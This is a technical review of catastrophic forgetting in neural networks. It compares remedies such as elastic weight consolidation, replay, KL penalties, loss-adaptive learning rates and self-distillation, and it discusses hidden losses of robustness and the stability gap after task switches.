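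A harder test used sets of ten Atari games, which a single network learned in turn and sometimes revisited. Each game added up to one point to the score, with one point for human-level play. With plain training, the total stayed below one because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. Three other components helped besides the EWC penalty: a module for recognising the current game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a short-term store of recent play for each game.

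Kirkpatrick and colleagues then checked the importance values by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the values did help identify which weights mattered. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to these values, did just as much damage as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. The values therefore understated the importance of some weights and allowed harmful changes to them. This is the opposite of the error in the two-weight model, where the diagonal approximation blocks a harmless change.

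### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) sorts remedies for forgetting into three families by how they store and use information about old tasks.

| | Replay | Penalties on change | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Old examples, or a model that generates imitations of them | Old weights with importance values, or a copy of the old model | Weights, or a record of which weights to use, for each task |
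| Main costs | Storage and repeated training on old material; possible privacy problems | Less freedom to learn the new task | A growing network, or less free capacity for each later task |
| Where it fails | The stored or imitated examples represent the old task badly | The approximation is poor, or the tasks need conflicting changes | The system cannot tell which task an input belongs to |

Replay is the most direct remedy because it measures error on earlier tasks while the network trains on a new one. However, a network can overfit a small store of examples and perform well on those while forgetting the rest of the task. Storage also grows if every new task needs its own examples.

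Artificial examples can stand in for old training data that is no longer available. In 1995 Anthony Robins fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training data. This reduced forgetting, though less than real old examples did. De Lange and colleagues point out that when inputs are large images, random ones cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs.

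Imitations can also preserve accidental outputs that don't need to be kept, as the two-weight model shows. After training on A, the input (0, 1) produces an output of 0.5. Rehearsing that pair would hold w₂ at 0.5 and block the solution that fits both tasks. Language models can generate more realistic practice material, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses such text for replay.

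Penalty methods don't need old examples. EWC stores each weight's old value and importance, and it can combine the penalties from several tasks into one. Other methods penalise changes in outputs instead. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) runs the old model on the new task's inputs and trains the new model to produce similar outputs for the old task's categories. This works poorly when the new inputs differ greatly from the old ones, because the old model's outputs on them may contain little information about the old task.

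Giving each task separate parameters can rule out forgetting. In the two-weight model, freezing (0.5, 0.5) for A and adding a second pair of weights for B would solve both tasks exactly. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) argues that parameter-isolation methods can offer stronger guarantees than penalties, although many of them rely on the same kind of quadratic approximation to the old task's penalty as EWC does. However, old tasks cannot improve through later learning if their weights stay frozen.

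The system must also choose the right weights for each input. *Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) notes that such methods often need a task label at test time. A conservation group knows which camera took each photo, so it could keep separate weights for each site. But a chatbot user does not say which stage of training covered the subject of their question. A second network can guess the task, but its mistakes add to the error rate.

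De Lange and colleagues compared 11 methods on three sequences of image-classification tasks. All the methods they considered representative did well on a small, balanced dataset. This was not true on a large, unbalanced collection of nature photos or a sequence of very different recognition tasks, where methods that strictly separate the parameters for each task did best. But the tests supplied the task label for every image, which removes the main difficulty for those methods.

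They also found that researchers often tune the strength of a penalty using held-out data from all the tasks. A system that no longer has its old data could not do this, so published results may be too optimistic. In their own comparison, they set the strength using only data from the current task. They start with the strongest protection and weaken it until the network learns the new task well enough.

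### Erased and inaccessible knowledge

A network that scores zero on an old task may have lost the relevant information, or it may still have the information but no longer use it to produce the answer. A small adjustment can restore performance if the information is still there, but otherwise the network has to learn it again.

An early test of forgetting measured how long networks took to relearn old material. In 1989, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. French's review reports that later work found some forgetting was deeper. However, relearning changes the whole network, so fast relearning may reflect generally useful features as well as surviving memories.

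A linear probe changes much less. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, a 2022 paper, freezes the network, fits a new linear classifier to its internal features using the old task's training data, and tests that classifier on held-out examples. Doing this before and after the new training gives

representation forgetting = probe accuracy before − probe accuracy after

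If ordinary accuracy falls sharply but probe accuracy stays the same, the features still distinguish the old categories and the problem is in the readout, the final step that turns features into answers. If both fall sharply, the features have lost information, at least in a form a linear classifier can use.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an image classifier's accuracy on its first task fell from 54.8% to zero after training on later tasks. Replacing only the final linear layer restored accuracy to about 41%, or 75.7% of its original level. Using features from earlier layers restored even more, so most of the damage was near the output.

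Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a network that never learned the old task. *Erased, but Not Gone*, a June 2026 study, examined methods for deliberately removing one category from an image classifier. After removal by a method called SCRUB, the classifier never identified that category correctly, but a probe did so 46% of the time, close to the result for a network retrained without the category. General visual features allow some success, so the 46% score is not evidence that information about the category remained. Four other methods left probe accuracy between 70% and 83%, which suggests that some did.

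The two-weight model illustrates the same point. After training on B, doubling the model's output gives the right answers to both tasks. But task A has only one example, and almost any weights would give the right answer to that example if the experimenter could rescale the output to fit.

With that comparison, the probe separates the two cases fairly well. Accuracy near its earlier level means the knowledge is inaccessible, and accuracy near that of the untrained comparison suggests erasure. Many networks fall in between. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used a linear correction to realign an updated network's features with the old ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task, but recovery was incomplete for every training method tested except LwF, so some information had probably been erased.

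When the old task has only a few possible answers, a simpler check for language models is to compare the probabilities of those answers alone. After Ruscio and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on news topics with a new set of answer words, it gave no correct labels on the earlier sentiment task in any of three runs. Yet the correct sentiment label was more probable than the incorrect one for 63%, 78% and 81% of the texts, where guessing would give 50%. The model could still partly distinguish positive texts from negative ones, but other words had become more likely than either label.

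Stronger evidence comes from restoring old answers without any training on old examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, did this for facts in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They first worked out the mechanism in a small network that matches keys, which represent questions, with answers. All the keys share a component of strength α. To a first approximation, training on new facts moves the internal state h of every old fact in the same direction:

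dh/dt = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

This is another example of gradient overlap, where α is the amount of overlap. The shift makes the new kinds of answer more likely for every question, while the old facts keep their relative positions. Smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate more slowly and cause lasting damage.

They then fine-tuned OLMo on new facts, and its recall of old ones collapsed. They took the total change in each weight matrix and subtracted its largest component, which should contain most of the common shift. Recall of the old facts largely returned, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but the edited model recalled more old facts than an ordinarily trained model that had learned the new facts equally well. The edit used no old facts, so the restored answers must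 still have been stored in the weights.

In one experiment, where the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without an edit as training continued on the new facts alone, then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall did not recover on its own, though the edit still restored most of it. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful for the new facts and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

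Knowledge that first becomes inaccessible during training can be erased if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training with some of its rules removed. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the removed rules, but could still interpret sequences that did. They lost that ability only after many times more training.

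The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate. The time before the models stopped using the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if a consistent gradient drives the change. The time before they lost the underlying representations was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, as expected if random variation between batches makes the weights drift. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make the first loss take about ten times as long and the second about a hundred times as long.

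A model trained on English and French and then on English alone stopped writing French well before 100 training steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that point. Adding French back to the training data before the deterioration restored the language immediately. When French was added back later, the model relearned it much less readily.

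## What determines how much a language model forgets

Two language models can learn the same new task equally well yet forget very different amounts. Some researchers attribute the difference to the model's spare capacity and the size of its training steps. Others attribute it to how far training moves the model's behaviour from the original, or to the weights for words that rarely occur in the new data. Gradient interference may underlie all of these explanations, but each leads to a different remedy.

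### Spare capacity and the size of the steps

Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data, so their remedy penalises that change directly:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual loss for predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) in the new text, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old predictions. L_replay is computed on old text. It can be the same next-token loss or the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the updated model π:

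KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over every possible next token y. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and grows when the updated model assigns little probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the current model and replayed its output in place of the old training text. They first tried this on a model with 2 million parameters, which learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Under ordinary training, learning each new task wiped out the earlier ones, but with self-generated replay the model forgot nothing.

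Their largest test trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they prompted the model with only the start-of-document marker and let it write. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks. The penalty worked equally well on a public dataset from another model's training. But using the next-token loss on that public dataset caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning did, perhaps because it made the model learn a second new distribution. The KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions close to its old ones, so the source of the text matters less.

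Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model whose capacity is already full. Earlier work estimated the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues trained two models of this size on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text as replay. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and changing the penalty weight λ only changed the tradeoff between the two languages.

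Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less, though replay had a larger effect than size. The capacity limit could matter in practice, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and loss instead of measuring it.

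They also found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps to reach the same loss on the new data. Replay removed most of this trade-off by allowing fast training at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

In larger models, a low learning rate can cost accuracy as well as time. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, show that under standard smoothness assumptions, the forgetting caused by one step is at most

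C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The square root appears because the gradient's size is at most proportional to √L. They therefore set η in proportion to 1/√L, so that training takes small steps while the model's predictions are far from the new data and larger steps later. The table shows results for models learning facts about 200 invented authors. The old-benchmark figures are average changes across four general tests.

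| Learning rate | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Adapted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A lack of capacity cannot explain most of the forgetting under the ordinary schedule, because the same models learned the same facts about as well under the adaptive schedule and forgot little or nothing. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that high-loss steps cause most of the forgetting.

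### Distance from the original model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested both methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model. They trained dozens of versions with each method and compared them at equal accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the models' old abilities as it improved accuracy on the new task, while RL left them nearly unchanged.

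Finding out why required far more training runs than is practical with large models, so the experiments used a small network. It learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then was trained further on the digits alone. It answered the digit task with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

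The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π) averaged over inputs from the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against it, the runs from both methods fell along one curve, with an R² of 0.96. The R² was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in internal activations. In the language models, KL gave an R² of 0.71. The measure is convenient because it requires no old data.

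A single image shows why RL tends to stay closer. Suppose the original network, given an even digit, puts 18% on each of the five even answers and 2% on each odd one. RL samples answers from these probabilities and reinforces the correct ones. If it simply removes the wrong answers, each even digit ends up with 20%. Now suppose the supervised examples label every even image "0", as one of the toy datasets did. The network must move all its probability to that answer. Both results are perfectly accurate, but the first is 0.11 nats from the original and the second 1.71. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

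*RL's Razor* proves that removing the wrong answers gives the accurate distribution closest to the original. Under idealised conditions that real networks do not generally meet, RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest accurate distribution the model can represent. The proof and the example measure closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting in the toy setting with an R² of 0.93, slightly less well than KL(π₀ ‖ π).

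If staying close to the original model's outputs protects old abilities, supervised fine-tuning should do as well as RL when its examples are close to those outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task simple enough that they could compute, for every image, the accurate distribution closest to the original model's. A network trained on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained with RL. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. RL's advantage in the toy setting therefore came from the answers it trained on, and other methods can gain the same advantage by training on similar answers.

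RL usually also makes wrong answers less likely, which supervised fine-tuning does not, but this difference had little effect on forgetting. A form of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method, while a method that learned from fixed sets of right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

### Where distance predicts poorly

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Retaining by Doing* that Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters forget less when trained with RL than with supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B learned an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. RL raised its accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering its average on other tasks.

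Their results give much weaker support for KL as a predictor. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. The R² of 0.71 in *RL's Razor* came from fitting a curve, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The table gives the KL from the original model and, after the slash, the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in points.

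| Model and new task | Supervised, a larger model's answers | Supervised, own correct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 48.4 / 28.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 9.2 / 11.9 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 846.6 / 29.5 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

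RL has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Of the two supervised versions, the one with the larger KL forgot less in every row, but on a third task, following instructions, it forgot more, as predicted. The KL values also can't be compared across tasks, since a KL of 3.0 went with a loss of 14 points in one case and a KL of 70.6 went with no loss in another. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the mismatch.

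The forgetting in models trained on their own answers is the hardest to explain. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the original model and kept the correct ones for training. According to the proof in *RL's Razor*, this filtering gives the accurate distribution closest to the original model's, so training on the result should have caused little forgetting. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that a few samples per question, each used twice, represent a distribution poorly. The model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

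Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reached its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting when the current model generated new training answers before each pass through the questions. Models trained with RL also forgot little, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Both results suggest that training on answers the current model would give is the main way to limit forgetting.

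Their simulations suggest that RL may protect old abilities only when the model can already do something close to the new task. They represented a model's behaviour as either a single bell curve or separate curves for old and new behaviour, and trained it towards a new target. With a single curve, the model had to move its only peak, and RL-style training lost slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised training did. With separate curves, RL-style training moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, unless the new peak started very far from its target.

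In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and looked for the cause of forgetting in its circuit, the set of attention heads that affect its answers. (Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text.) The original circuit had 297 heads. About 52% of them were still in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% after RL. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

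This does not refute *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. Their RL run also started from the supervised model, so they compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The model uses the circuit they traced to answer chemistry questions, so the circuit's survival is only indirect evidence about the circuits for other abilities. The result does suggest that a model's outputs on old tasks can change without loss of accuracy, for example if it words a correct answer differently. Marek and colleagues' penalty on such changes may therefore be stricter than necessary to prevent forgetting.

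### Words that the new data rarely use

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to one part of the model. A language model has a list of weights for each token, called its output embedding. Multiplying this list by the model's internal summary h of the text so far gives the token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. The gradient of the loss for token t's embedding is

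(p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token

p_t h if it is not

where p_t is the probability the model gave it. When an English model trains on Korean text, most English words are never the correct next token. Every step therefore pushes their scores down slightly, and nothing pushes them back up.

These pushes are tiny, but the Adam optimizer enlarges them. It divides its average of each weight's past gradients by a running measure of their size, plus a small constant ε. For a weight whose gradient stays near some value g, the step is about

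η × g / (g + ε)

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a typical output-embedding weight with g = 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves at 83% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts that to 0.05%. Gradients in the rest of the network are typically hundreds of times larger, so with the same ε, a weight there with g = 2 × 10⁻⁵ would still move at 17% of the full rate.

Han and colleagues tested the explanation by freezing different groups of weights while models trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the main body of the network removed 0.4% to 12%.

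Raising ε for the output embeddings alone also reduced forgetting, by 39% to 68% in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and on average these models did not learn less. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its best learning rate but benefited at a lower one. In two of six runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

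A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculated the share of positions in the old text where the correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For one model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and loss rose by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.51 nats respectively. The ranking also held for the two other models they tested this way, but the count doesn't predict the amount of forgetting.

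Where forgetting arises depends on the training data, though. When two of the models trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already knew, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting came from the body of the network, where the weights that cause it also store new learning. Freezing one large group of those weights removed 28% of the forgetting in one model and 40% in the other, but reduced learning by 6% and 4%, respectively.

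Han and colleagues tried to reverse the forgetting after training by removing the shared drift in the embeddings of absent tokens. This recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten, because other changes during training had compensated for the drift. Palit and colleagues had more success restoring old facts, but they edited matrices throughout the network, and their models had been trained on new facts, which is a much smaller change than learning a new language.

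### How far the explanations agree

The explanations mostly describe different limits on the same process. Capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, and the training answers and step sizes determine how far a model exceeds it. Two of the remedies may work for the same reason. A model gives fairly high probability to answers it wrote itself, so training on them produces a low loss and, by Prashant and colleagues' bound, less risk of forgetting per step.

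The KL and output-embedding accounts are harder to reconcile. If a model already gives English words very little probability in Korean text, lowering it further barely changes the KL on that text, even though it could ruin the model's English. KL measured on the new task could therefore fail to reflect this kind of forgetting. Staying close to the original model also limits learning when the new task calls for very different outputs. In Han and colleagues' tests on Korean, a penalty on KL from the original model and a low constant learning rate each reduced forgetting only by reducing learning.

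Combining replay with a larger ε in Adam reduces forgetting more than either does alone. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning Korean, using old text for 1% of the training data removed 28% of the forgetting, raising ε removed 70%, and doing both removed 80%. In OLMo 2 1B, the figures were 38%, 43% and 74%.

The largest model in any of these comparisons had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Within this range, size gave no clear protection against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter model forgot little at first, but in a longer run its forgetting rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats as training went from 40 to 160 million tokens. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, but only among models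 with equal pretraining loss, where the smaller ones had less spare capacity.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

RL needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) tries to keep RL's advantage while learning from example answers alone. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and an example answer in its context, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, so it learns from the example without having to copy it word for word.

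SDFT relies on the teacher being accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them when given an example in its context, which is how it acts as the teacher. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. When one model learned three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved its performance on the earlier tasks, while with supervised fine-tuning its performance on each task fell once training on the next began.

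SDFT uses the model as its own teacher, so it works less well when the model is weak. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. They expect the advantage to grow in frontier models, but three model sizes are too few to show that.

The broadest test so far, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It covered 1,200 training runs on two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Some tasks contradicted what the models already knew, such as base-nine arithmetic that wasn't labelled as base nine. Models still learned the most from supervised fine-tuning on most tasks, but they also forgot more. At the same level of learning, most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

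Zuin and colleagues also varied who wrote the practice responses. Using the teacher's responses instead of the model's own made almost no difference to retention and greatly improved learning on the contradictory tasks. This is evidence against the idea that training on the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) seems to find the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than training on the student's own. But that comparison also changed the loss. The supervised version learned from single sampled tokens, while Zuin and colleagues used the teacher's full probabilities even on text the teacher had written. Marek and colleagues found that full probabilities protect old abilities better than sampled tokens, so the form of the training signal may matter as much as who wrote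 the text.

Researchers are still studying why self-distillation on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Learning without Overwriting*, a theory paper from October 2026, sets out to explain the difference. *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, Thinking Machines Lab's guide to running the method, warns that it will probably work poorly on recent Qwen models that reason at length, unless the developer regenerates the example answers for those models.

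## Losses of robustness and learning ability that retention scores miss

Most studies of forgetting test a model on its old tasks after it has finished learning new ones. A model can score well on this retention test even if it has become worse at learning or at handling altered versions of the old tasks. It may also have failed badly during training and recovered before the test.

### Forgetting that appears only on altered scenes

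In 2026 Liu, Kim and colleagues reported that large pretrained robot-control models barely forget when trained with replay. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, reproduced the result and then changed the test. They used Pi0, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot arm's movements. It learned simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite the arm moves a bowl to a plate from different starting places, and in the Object suite it puts different groceries in a basket. The Goal suite varies the goal within one scene, and LIBERO-10 varies all three.

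Pi0 learned the ten tasks of each suite in order, with 10,000 training steps per task. From the second task on, half of every batch came from a replay buffer of 1,000 frames per earlier task. After each task, Ruiz and colleagues tested the model on every task learned so far, in the original scenes and in altered ones. The alterations changed the background, lighting, camera angle, object layout, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction, or added sensor noise. Forgetting in the table is the average fall in success rate since the model first learned each task, so a negative value means improvement.

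| Suite | Original scenes: success when first learned | Original scenes: forgetting | Altered scenes: success when first learned | Altered scenes: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The model did worse on altered scenes from the start, which is ordinary distribution shift. In the Object suite, new lighting lowered success only from 0.91 to 0.87, while a new starting position for the robot lowered it to 0.21. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports average drops of 25 to 42 points in 17 released robot models under alterations fixed before the task began. This weakness therefore does not depend on learning tasks in sequence.

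Success on altered scenes also often fell to about zero after the model had learned just one or two more tasks. Forgetting seems to have been smallest on LIBERO-10, but initial success there was only 0.18. In every suite, forgetting amounted to at least three-quarters of the initial success on altered scenes.

Replay can allow this because it corrects errors only on the stored examples. In the two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting, replay moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) and kept the answer to task A's input, (1, 1), at 1. Suppose the correct answer to an altered input, (1.5, 0.5), is also 1. The old weights give 1, but the new ones give 0.5. No weights in this small model fit both of these inputs and the new task's input. A large network might have weights that fit all three, but replaying the original scenes doesn't train it to fit the altered ones.

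Ruiz and colleagues looked for a common cause of the failures. In the Spatial and Object suites, different alterations tended to cause failures on the same tasks at the same stages of training, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. A separate weakness for each alteration, such as trouble with new camera angles, would not produce this pattern. The model's internal features also changed more on altered scenes than on the original ones. This difference was small in the part that processes images and largest, though noisy, in the part that produces actions.

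Linear probes then tested whether the features still contained useful information, by predicting the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was moving. Probes fitted on the original scenes usually failed on altered ones. For the object's position, their median R² was −1.32 on the features that combine vision and language, which is worse than always guessing the average position. Probes fitted on altered scenes did better in most cases, though not as well as probes fitted and tested on the original scenes. Much of the information therefore remained, but in a form that a probe fitted to the original scenes could not use.

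However, this misalignment may not explain the forgetting. The probe carried over from the original scenes did worst in 96.6% of the combinations of task and training stage for the gripper and 92.9% for the object, and the model probably still coped with altered scenes in many of those combinations. The probe evidence is also correlational, and the study covers one model, one replay method and one training run per suite. A few combinations of task and alteration had as few as four test scenes. Comparing Pi0 with a copy trained on all ten tasks at once would show how much of the loss comes from learning them in sequence.

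To detect this kind of forgetting, developers need altered versions of each old task, and must test the model on them when it first learns the task and again after each later task. A single test at the end would not separate the model's initial weakness from what it lost later.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

The term "out-of-distribution forgetting" comes from a different experiment, in which the training data were altered and the test data were not. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, taught networks to recognise handwritten digits one at a time. In 90% of the training images of the digit 3, they set a faint four-pixel square in the corner to a fixed value. A network trained on these images with a method that restricts weight changes had 92.9% accuracy on clean 3s just after learning them, compared with 99.5% for a network trained without the square.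 After the remaining digits had been learned, accuracy on clean 3s was 51.9% for the network trained with the square and 89.3% for the one trained without it.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the method mainly protected the network's response to the altered 3s, leaving its response to clean 3s vulnerable. The square had a negligible effect when networks learned all the classes together, so the damage depended on learning them in sequence. Replay methods also lost accuracy. On small colour photos, a similar change to one class lowered the final accuracy of the replay method iCaRL on that class from 68.9% to 55.1%. The one method they tested that gives tasks separate parameters showed no loss.

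Fine-tuning can also remove robustness that a model gained in pretraining. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight ImageNet variants, which include sketches, cartoons and corrupted photos. They then measured the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The table shows averages for one architecture. The accuracy after fine-tuning is the starting accuracy plus the average change.

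| Pretraining data | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Average change | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 42% | +1.3 points | 43% |
| ImageNet, 21,000 categories, with augmentation | 57% | −5.5 points | 51% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 61% | −38.0 points | 23% |
| LAION-2B, two billion captioned images | 60% | −38.1 points | 22% |

The models that were most robust before fine-tuning became the least robust. The amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter, since a model pretrained on LAION-2B lost more accuracy when fine-tuned on fewer images per category. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photos from the validation set had a similar effect, so unfamiliar image styles do not explain the loss. Hwang and colleagues could not explain why extensive pretraining made the damage worse.

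Training only the final layer limited the LAION-2B model's loss to 2.0 points, but this method usually gives lower accuracy on the new data. Elastic weight consolidation limited the loss to 12.5 points, while with Learning without Forgetting it was still 33.9 points.

A retention test would have detected some of this damage, because the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet also fell. But such a test can mislead when the fine-tuning data includes copies of the test photos. After the model pretrained on 1,000 categories was fine-tuned on corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation photos, its accuracy on the clean originals rose from 79.2% to 99.8%. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose photos it had not trained on, fell from 66.4% to 61.1%. Ruiz and colleagues later found a case in which robustness collapsed even though retention was good without this kind of contamination.

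### Collapse just after a task switch

A model that does well on a retention test may still have failed at its old tasks for part of its training. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every weight update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply just after each switch to a new task, then partly or fully recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap.

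De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 categories of photos, split into 20 tasks. At the end, its average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%. For each earlier task, they also recorded the lowest accuracy at any point after the network had learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 updates missed the lowest points and gave an average of 3.6%.

This probably happens because most remedies for forgetting react only after some damage has occurred. In ordinary replay, as in gradient episodic memory, well-learned old examples produce almost no gradient, so the new task determines the first updates. As performance on the old tasks worsens, the replay gradient grows and the network relearns them. A penalty on weight changes has the same flaw, since it is zero until the weights move.

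The gap appears in the two-weight model even with unlimited replay. Training starts at (0.5, 0.5), which solves task A, and follows the combined error of A and B in very small steps. The model's answer to A falls from 1 to about 0.86, then returns to 1 as the weights approach (0, 1). Orthogonal gradient descent takes a straight path between the same two points, and the answer to A stays at 1 throughout.

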